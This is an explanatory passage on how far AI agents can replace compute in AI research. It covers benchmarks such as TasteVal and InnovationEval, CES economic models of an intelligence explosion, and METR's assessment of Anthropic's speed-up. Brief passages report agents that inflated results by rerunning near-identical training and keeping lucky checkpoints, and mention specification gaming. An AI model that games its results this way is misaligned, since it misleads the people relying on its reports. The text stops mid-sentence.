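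If the gain is real, it saves 11 of 40 GPU-hours, worth about $28 at the $2.50 per hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. The extra tokens cost roughly $140, based on their other cost figures. On one chip, that is more than they save, so they are worth buying only if the lab is in a hurry. But the token cost need not rise with the size of the experiments. With 100 chips per experiment, the same improvement would save 1,100 GPU-hours, or $2,750, and the savings would exceed the token cost with more than about five chips. This assumes that the benefit carries over to larger experiments, which nobody has tested.

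A researcher with perfect judgement could predict a result and skip the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main study, given the earlier results of the same run. The best models closed about half the gap between the naive guess of repeating the last score and the limit set by random noise.

Models still did worse than the experts at telling real improvements from noise. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

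The 2.3 may overstate the models' ability, because every task came with a reliable score that usually took less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule and the validation data for four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell to 49 and 40 percent of their earlier values. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and it was partly due to the experts having been able to see their scores. The 2.3 may also be too low, because an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, while an expert's run cost $9,123, nearly all of it salary. An agent with 30 times the money might have done much better.

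### Why agents win with small budgets and lose with large ones

In July 2026, METR used the expenditure horizon to measure whether an agent can make good use of a larger budget. The horizon is the budget at which an agent and human researchers would improve something by the same amount. The agent achieves more than people with a budget below the horizon and less with one above it. The budget includes the cost of experiments as well as tokens or wages.

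METR tried this on the version of the nanoGPT speedrun in which contestants minimise training time on eight H100s. It estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that cutting the time by 1 percent takes a person about 16 hours and costs about $2,500. It then gave agents 32 H100s and up to $10,000 per run. The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026.

Claude Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored zero because their apparent improvements disappeared when METR reran them. For $3,300, Opus 4.8 and a human contributor would each cut the training time by about 1.3 percent. After spending $10,000, Opus 4.8 had cut it by about 1.5 percent, while human contributors would be expected to cut it by 4 percent.

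The numbers depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. Opus 4.8's horizon would shrink to $120 if people needed $1,000 per percent and grow to $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The estimate also leaves out most of the work behind ideas that contributors took from published papers.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* offers an explanation for the crossing point. It compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent can pick the low ones faster and more cheaply than a person, but once those are gone, spending another $1,000 on the agent achieves little, while a person can still reach higher branches. Agents therefore look better than people on a short test and worse on a long one. In an earlier METR experiment, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours per task, but the experts were slightly ahead when both had eight hours.

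The agents' changes to nanoGPT are consistent with this. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions, mostly different combinations of a few settings. The maintainer of the speedrun judged about 70 percent of the agents' ideas good enough to accept, but considered most of them minor adjustments that would not help with other models. The exceptions included a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing the steps of its own runs.

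Cheaper or more plentiful chips would not have changed the result much. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents used the chips inefficiently. But the agents progressed so slowly late in a run that getting the same improvements at half the price would move the horizon only slightly. The two human contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPU time for all their records, and one of them said that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

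METR's dollar figures from July are probably too low for the models of December, which are likely to do better. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, in which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Anthropic's newer model Fable improved on the best existing solution, which the other two could not do.

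### Searching for settings and inventing methods

The hardest improvements to find are new methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe InnovationEval, a test that Epoch AI built around a recent post-training paper. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not seen the paper, each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one.

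Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved 15 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol also appears to have copied the method from earlier work. Fable 5's method did not help.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". With more GPU-hours, they could have done more of the same, so they probably didn't lack compute.

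The Athanor agents used almost the same amount of GPU time for post-training, and matched Alibaba's own model after settling early on one recipe of known methods. The two projects used different models, and the Athanor agents could read the web. Still, the contrast suggests that about $10,000 of GPU time achieves a lot when known methods are good enough, and much less when the agent has to find a new one.

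Knowing the right idea helped, but these models still did not match the SDPO paper's score. GPT-6 Astra, which had apparently memorised the paper, used a partial version of the method and got the highest score of any model. Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short even when given the text of the paper. More inference might help models get a known method working, for example by letting them find out why it fails at first, but Owen and Bye's summary doesn't compare different token budgets.

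A human team with 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO might also have failed InnovationEval, because SDPO is a published success and many human research projects of the same size produce nothing worth publishing. The study also covers only one invention.

Other open-ended tests, however, support the same conclusion. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. With six days and thousands of dollars of compute, the agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. In November 2026, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable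 Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

These failures don't contradict the multiplier of 2.3, because an agent could do well on TasteVal without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that agents submitted. Some followed a standard recipe and others combined or modified known methods, but none contained a new component, and neither did the experts' solutions. Both people and agents searched among known ideas within 40 GPU-hours, and the best agent searched faster than the people did.

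The saving for a whole lab therefore depends on how much of its compute goes into that kind of search. Suppose half of a lab's experiment compute goes into tuning and combining known methods, where agents match people with 1/2.3 of the compute, and the other half goes into looking for new methods, where agents save nothing. By Amdahl's law, the lab could do the same research with 72 percent of its chips, as if it had 1.4 times as many. That multiple could not rise above 2, however good the agents became at tuning and combining known methods.

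The lab could also move the freed chips to the search for new methods, which would then have 57 percent more compute. Agents like those in InnovationEval might spend much of it on repeat runs. A company whose researchers have more ideas than chips would gain more. OpenAI may be such a company, since its other projects quickly took up most of the GPUs that the Astra restrictions freed.

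## Economic models of whether research labour can replace compute

Agents cost little compared with the experiments they launch, so a company could multiply its research labour long before it could multiply its chips. How much this would speed up its research depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists have a standard formula in which one number measures this. Much of the debate about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace on a fixed stock of chips, is about the value of that number.

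### The ceiling in the production function

A production function gives the output that a combination of inputs can produce. The usual one in this debate is

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, from people and agents together. All three equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, says how much compute matters at the start: 1 percent more compute raises Y by α percent, and 1 percent more labour raises it by 1 − α percent. The number ρ says how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution instead:

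σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ percent more compute per researcher, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. Economists call the production function CES, for constant elasticity of substitution, because σ is the same for every mix of inputs.

Now let labour grow without limit while compute stays at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the labour term disappears. What remains is

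highest possible Y = α^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −1, Y cannot exceed 2, so even an unlimited supply of researchers could only double the pace of progress. The limit is 4 at ρ = −0.5 and 32 at ρ = −0.2.

As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^α L^(1−α), which has no ceiling. Labour still has diminishing returns. With α = 0.5, a hundred times as much labour makes progress ten times as fast. If ρ is above zero, labour replaces compute well enough that research could continue without experiments.

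| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

The table gives the speed-up for α = 0.5. With ten times the labour, the speed-up is between 1.8 and 3.2 for every value of ρ shown, so a company at that stage would have trouble telling whether the speed-up had a low ceiling.

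The ceiling also depends heavily on α. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) shows that when a company divides its research budget optimally, each input's share of spending equals its weight. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute takes the other two thirds of research budgets, α is about 0.67, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6.

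### Davidson's case that compute binds late

Researchers at Epoch AI once used the formula to argue that an explosion could end early. They cited an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Other estimates of ρ for the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, giving ceilings of about 2 to 100. Because ideas also get harder to find, progress would slow down after reaching such a ceiling.

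Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He argues partly that the economic estimates are hard to get right and typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust a ceiling of 6, but it doesn't by itself show that the true ceiling is higher.

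Estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because a firm can't do much with a sudden influx of workers until it has invented production methods that suit them. Davidson thinks an AI company with millions of fast-thinking agents might reorganise its research in days or weeks, while a manufacturer would need years. But part of that reorganisation would be learning which small experiments predict the results of large ones, and the agents would have to run some large experiments to find out.

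Labour can in principle substitute for compute completely, because agents could do all of an experiment's arithmetic in their own reasoning instead of running it. This is impractical because agents also run on chips and would need far more computation than the experiment.

The economic estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, and leave out the effect of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was a factor of six. If that is right, a ceiling of 6 on the speed-up is hard to believe, because a staff of top human researchers would already reach it and smarter researchers could add nothing more.

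In the formula, however, better researchers who each count as several ordinary ones increase L, which helps only up to the same ceiling. They raise the ceiling only if they get more out of each experiment. If good judgement multiplies the value of every GPU-hour by m, the ceiling becomes m × α^(1/ρ). Claude Opus 5.5's compute multiplier of 2.3 would raise a ceiling of 32 to 74, but only for research that searches among known methods.

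Better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. On this view, the number of experiments is the input that matters, and it can grow while the stock of chips stays fixed. A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the final training run matter. Davidson replies that progress did not slow as those became rarer worldwide, but they could have become rarer worldwide without becoming rarer at any one company. A company whose training budget grew a hundredfold could still have used half of it on tests a thousandth of the size of its final run, and it would have run as many of them as before.

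Davidson gives more weight to how low the economic ceilings are. Abundant labour could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, stop them early and optimise every part of the software, whereas a washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities. Davidson therefore finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 rather implausible, but grants that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

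Forethought's 2024 interviews were summarised as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times from 900 times the labour. If α is 0.5, that range implies a ρ between about −1 and −0.07, so the experts' intuitions span almost the whole table.

Davidson's last argument, in a list ordered roughly from least to most important, is that there are several routes to better AI. In the CES formula with a negative ρ, the scarcest input limits progress. But if AI can improve through better tools around the model, through data that models generate, or through extrapolation from tiny experiments, then only one of these routes has to avoid the compute bottleneck. However, a route that needs little compute may yield only limited progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some earlier analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low, and that correcting them makes an explosion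 look more likely. It also points out that the same analyses ignored innovations that pay off mainly at large scale, which counts against an explosion because those innovations need compute.

### The evidence from AlexNet onwards

The growth of compute and labour since 2012 provides another argument for a ρ near zero. Since AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom that year, the compute available for experiments has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude, and the labour in frontier AI research by perhaps three or four. Either input can be the bottleneck in the CES formula, so if ρ is well below zero, a shortage of labour should by now be limiting the use of that compute.

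Suppose compute and labour mattered equally in 2012, and compute has since grown by a factor of 100 million and labour by a factor of 10,000. With ρ = −0.4, doubling today's compute would speed up progress by only 1.5 percent, and companies would be unlikely to spend tens of billions of dollars for so small a gain. If the two matter equally today instead, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by only 1.5 percent, which is also hard to believe. With ρ = −0.1, both speedups would be 21 percent.

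This counts strongly against a low ρ if the input is raw compute, but much less if the input is the number of experiments near frontier size. Final training runs have also grown enormously, so the number of such experiments a company can afford may have stayed level or fallen. The history could also fit an asymmetric formula in which extra compute always helps but extra labour helps only up to a point.

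Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite limits on compute at 10 to 40 percent. An explosion here means at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) in under a year, without new hardware. Davidson expects that a shortage of compute would probably not block the early stages but could well block later ones. Davidson also writes that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but with 1,000 times the labour the formula already gives a speed-up of 10 at ρ = −0.2 and 32 at ρ = 0.

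### Two opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ from AI companies themselves. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. If companies minimise their costs, the CES formula implies that

ln(compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

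The slope of this line is σ. If chips halve in price relative to wages and σ is 1, a company doubles its compute per employee, so compute's share of the budget stays the same. The share falls if σ is below 1, because the company less than doubles its compute per employee, and rises if σ is above 1.

Over the decade, the price of compute fell steeply relative to wages, and companies bought much more compute per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, at 2.58. In this version of the model, the two are good substitutes, and a fixed supply of compute does not cap research output as labour grows.

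They then changed the input from compute to the number of frontier-scale experiments, defined as a company's research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

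| Sample or method | σ with research compute as the input | σ with frontier-scale experiments as the input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

The standard errors in brackets allow for uncertainty in the data. Taken at face value, they put the main frontier-scale estimate below about 0.72 with 97.5 percent confidence, which implies a ceiling of at most 6 when α is 0.5. The estimate with raw compute is less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they call the results qualitatively similar in every test. It drops from above 1 to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently, although the error is large enough that the true value could be 1 or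 slightly more.

The same accounts can support both answers. For example, a hypothetical company has 100 researchers, whose pay never changes, and spends $30 million a year on research compute. Some years later, each operation costs a tenth as much, and the company spends $120 million a year on compute for the same 100 researchers. It therefore uses 40 times as much compute, and σ = log 40 ÷ log 10 = 1.6.

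But frontier training runs have meanwhile grown a hundredfold, so a full-size experiment now costs $30 million instead of $3 million, and the company can afford four instead of ten. Experiments cost ten times as much and the company runs 2.5 times fewer of them, so σ = log 2.5 ÷ log 10 = 0.4. The company spends four times as much in both calculations, but it seems to be buying more of something because it is cheap if the input is compute, and paying more for something it can't do without if the input is experiments.

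Neither version is clearly right. Whitfill and Wu note that the raw-compute version has better data. But if that version described research correctly, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely.

Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's breakdown for the same company and year, which defines its categories differently, puts other R&D at about nine times the size of the final training runs. The size of the ratio doesn't affect σ, but a change in it over the decade would. Assuming a constant ratio also means that the number of frontier-scale experiments at each company never changes. The second version of the estimate uses that number as an input, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this version could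 be badly wrong as a result.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest randomly varying how much labour and compute research teams get, then comparing the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Why the size of experiments matters more than the elasticity

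The elasticity matters for an explosion because of what happens as the algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu put the CES formula inside a standard model of how researchers produce ideas:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and F is the research effort that the CES formula calculates from compute and labour. The parameter φ determines whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, λ (at most 1) accounts for duplicated work, and θ is a constant. If agents do the research on a fixed number of chips, better algorithms let more agents run, so labour grows in proportion to A.

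When σ > 1, research effort can grow along with labour, and progress explodes if φ + λ > 1. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the condition is φ + (1 − α)λ > 1, which is harder to meet. When σ < 1, research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion requires φ > 1. A fixed number of human researchers could then have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

These conditions assume that experiment compute stays fixed, even after accounting for better algorithms. Suppose instead that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments in the same proportion as the compute needed to run agents. Then both inputs grow with A, and so does research effort, whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion is again φ + λ > 1, and poor substitution no longer prevents one. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* similarly argues that the CES formula describes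 how inputs combine at one moment, while an explosion depends on whether accumulated ideas make the same inputs more productive later.

Efficiency gains don't free compute for more experiments if experiments have to grow with the final training run and companies put every gain into smarter models, as Dario Amodei has written that they do. A company that expected an intelligence explosion might instead keep its models at the same level for a while and use the gains to run more experiments and more agents.

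Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also treat this as the open question in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They interpret the limited data as ruling out a software-driven explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow. They consider it unclear whether experiments will need that much, because nobody knows how well small runs will keep predicting the results of large ones.

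### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

So far labour and compute have been separate inputs, as they are when people do the research. Agents run on chips too, so a company has to decide how many chips should run agents and how many should run their experiments. Suppose it has C chips and gives a share s of them to agents. If the agents' labour is proportional to their chips and progress follows a Cobb–Douglas function with exponents a for labour and b for experiments, then

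progress = (sC)^a × ((1 − s)C)^b

The best split is the one at which moving another chip in either direction gains nothing. That happens when a ÷ s = b ÷ (1 − s), which gives

best share for agents = a ÷ (a + b)

If labour and experiments matter equally, half the chips should run agents. If b is nine times a, a tenth of them should.

The same rule works for a budget in dollars. The Athanor project spent 9 percent of its budget on the agents' inference. Here a measures what extra agents add when experiment compute is fixed, and in that project they would probably have added little. The four agents already had similar ideas and kept the GPUs busy, so more copies would mostly have competed for the same chips. If a and b had been equal, spending so little on inference would have been a serious mistake, since raising its share of the budget from a tenth to a half would have increased the pace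 of progress by two thirds.

Progress is not very sensitive to the exact share. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, giving agents 20 percent of the chips instead of the ideal 10 percent slows progress by less than 4 percent.

Extra tokens may be more useful if each agent uses them to think longer. Jaffe and Sherburn tested Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort and in the version that kept thinking during experiments. Its compute multiplier rose with the number of tokens across the four settings. A lab can therefore run too many agents while letting each one think too little.

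Human researchers also affect the best share of chips to use for running agents. If humans do the same work as agents, and h is their labour as a fraction of what agents would supply with all the chips, the best share is (a − bh) ÷ (a + b). With a = b, it is 10 percent when h is 0.8 and 45 percent when h is 0.1. As agents improve, h shrinks and the best share rises. Something like this may be happening at OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research compute going to internal coding inference, but they quote the company's July 2026 statement that it had grown 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less.

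Once people supply only a small part of the labour, researchers could also estimate the elasticity of substitution from how a company splits its compute between agents and experiments. Suppose the best share for agents is half, and agents then become 100 times as productive per chip. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the best share stays at half. With ρ = −0.2, it falls to about 32 percent, because the company needs more experiments to make use of the extra labour. With Whitfill and Wu's σ of 2.58, it rises above 99 percent. A company that published its split over several years would help to settle the dispute over the elasticity.

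Inference and experiments can be separate limits on progress for a team with separate budgets for tokens and GPUs, but a company that can use the same chips for both is limited by its total compute, C. At the best split, one more chip adds the same amount of progress in either use, and progress rises with C^(a+b). More efficient inference then has the same effect as more chips. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, agents that need half as many chips for the same work raise the pace by 7 percent. A company with 780,000 research chips would need about 56,000 more to get the same increase. Experiments that need half as many chips raise the pace by 87 percent.

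### Waiting time and the quality of labour

None of these formulas includes evaluation time. In the Cobb–Douglas function with α = 0.5, 10,000 times the labour makes progress 100 times as fast, and there is no upper limit, so a company with enough agents could make a decade of progress in an afternoon. But a 3-billion-parameter test like the one by Zhao and colleagues takes three days regardless of the number of agents. If the number of serial rounds in a given period stays the same, each round has to produce 100 times as much improvement for progress to be 100 times as fast. Agents could achieve only part of that increase by testing more candidates at once and choosing them better.

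*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that economic models have neglected the generation time, which is the time for one trip round the feedback loop. Many of these models produce growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this can't happen, however large the improvement in each generation, unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress. The largest of these is the training run, which can take three months or more. A company could avoid some of that wait by improving one model repeatedly after its initial training, but nobody knows how far this can go.

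The formulas also treat labour as a quantity. Cunningham and colleagues allow for quality by counting a more capable agent as several weaker ones. Their rough figures, based on research from 2023, imply that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, is equivalent to running 16 to 35 percent more copies of an agent.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to this kind of conversion. If enough weak researchers could always match one strong researcher, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. More efficient agents finish the AI tasks faster, but only more capable agents can take over the human ones.

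This produces a ceiling of its own. If AI can do a share q of the tasks and the number of human researchers is fixed, then even unlimited agents can multiply research labour by at most

(1 − q)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, not between labour and compute. Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation. At that value, unlimited agents multiply research labour by at most 5.9 if half the tasks are automated, and by at most 366 if 90 percent are.

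Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, but its labour ceiling can be used as L in the CES formula. With α = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and a fixed stock of experiment compute, unlimited agents speed up progress by a factor of 2.2 if they can do half the tasks, and 8.4 if they can do 90 percent. Only agents that can do every task could approach the full factor of 32, and they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

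## What the speed-up measured at Anthropic says about compute

Estimating how far labour can replace compute requires measurements from a company whose researchers already rely on agents, as well as economic formulas. The most detailed public measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Other researchers have since disagreed about how much of the speed-up depended on extra chips.

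### What METR measured

METR's staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR took no payment apart from free tokens.

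The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, reports that the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. The second rate is 1.9 times the first, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analysing the scores give speed-up factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models in the trend gives 1.4. That figure is more accurate if Anthropic fell behind in 2025 and then caught up, but too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, because the tuning would have inflated the older scores and hidden some of the later progress. METR settled on an estimate of about 2 for well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

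The scores might also reflect a single jump rather than a feedback loop. Globaia cites an argument from the publication Scheme that both fit the data equally well, and that the real speed-up could be only 1.2 to 1.5 if one bigger training run caused the jump. That would make training compute the main cause, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores look like a single step, at Claude Mythos, only when unreleased models are left out. The unreleased models kept up the faster pace, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

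Anthropic's estimates had also been approaching two. In August, its public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July 15.

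METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026, and that other causes played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have multiplied it by about 1.7, which is 2 to the power 0.8. AI sped up the work mostly by helping people. It could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

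### What METR could publish about bottlenecks

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. The redactions cover intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These data would show how far compute limits Anthropic's research.

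In the short conclusion that was published, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. It also wrote that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project, and that it might be missing some. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR itself did not have unrestricted access.

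Even if METR is right, experiment compute could still be the binding limit on every project at Anthropic. Overall progress could speed up anyway if the company's stock of chips keeps growing quickly.

### Cotra's back-calculation

Cotra used the result of METR's assessment to infer how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers, but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

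The first step is from capabilities to software progress. A model's capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply the whole acceleration:

software speed-up = 2 + (growth rate of training compute ÷ old growth rate of software efficiency)

If software efficiency and training compute used to grow equally fast, software efficiency has to grow three times as fast as before for capabilities to improve twice as fast. If software efficiency used to grow twice as fast as training compute, the required increase is 2.5 times. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

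The second step is to work out how much labour faster software progress requires. In a Cobb–Douglas model that weights labour and experiment compute equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose a year of progress at the old pace doubles the labour needed for the next improvement, and hiring just keeps up. At twice the pace, the labour needed quadruples in a year, while hiring only doubles the supply. The uplift from AI then has to double during the year to keep progress at its new pace. Anthropic had already been moving faster for several months, so Cotra raises the estimate of current labour uplift to about 10.

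A labour uplift of 10 means that AI helps as much as if everyone at Anthropic could think, read, talk and type ten times faster. This is usually a larger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people working together rarely get ten times as much done.

The result depends heavily on the starting speed-up. The first two steps give a labour uplift of 2.1 to 2.6 with METR's lower figure of 1.3, and 16 to 25 with a speed-up of 3. These steps also assume that Anthropic's experiment compute grew no faster than before, which nobody outside the company can check.

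### How far to trust staff reports

Cotra notes that 10 is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report from their internal models. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced software developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Part of that error came from inexperience with the tools, which hardly applies to Anthropic's staff in 2026.

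Experienced users can also overestimate their uplift by counting work they would otherwise have skipped. If an agent takes an hour to build an elaborate project dashboard that would have taken a researcher a week to code, the researcher may count a week saved, even though they would never have spent a week on a dashboard. Such tasks raise reported uplift much more than they speed up research.

Surveys have other problems too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way, because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

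In a later survey, in March 2026, Anthropic staff reported a median uplift of 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, responded in April with *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt proposed that an uplift of 4 should mean Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having all its technical staff work four hours for every hour that passes, without AI. By that standard, Greenblatt thought 4 very unlikely and guessed about 1.55, with low confidence.

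Greenblatt also uses a simple model of how labour and compute combine:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

An uplift of 1.55 would make software progress about 1.27 times as fast in this model. This fits Greenblatt's forecast, quoted by Mowshowitz, of a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate for October is well above that forecast. Greenblatt's guess also predates Anthropic's later models, so it doesn't show that the uplift was still that low by autumn.

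METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problems of self-reports by using an experiment. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 over the older model. The pilot doesn't give the total uplift from AI, since nobody worked without it. If Opus 4.6 had made these people twice as fast as they would be alone, Fable 5 would have made them 3.6 times as fast. Optimizing a script with a clear score also suits agents better than most research does.

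### An estimate from code output

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before AI made much difference. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) used the figure to estimate labour uplift, though not everyone at METR agrees with the analysis.

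Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else. The simplest version of the model is then

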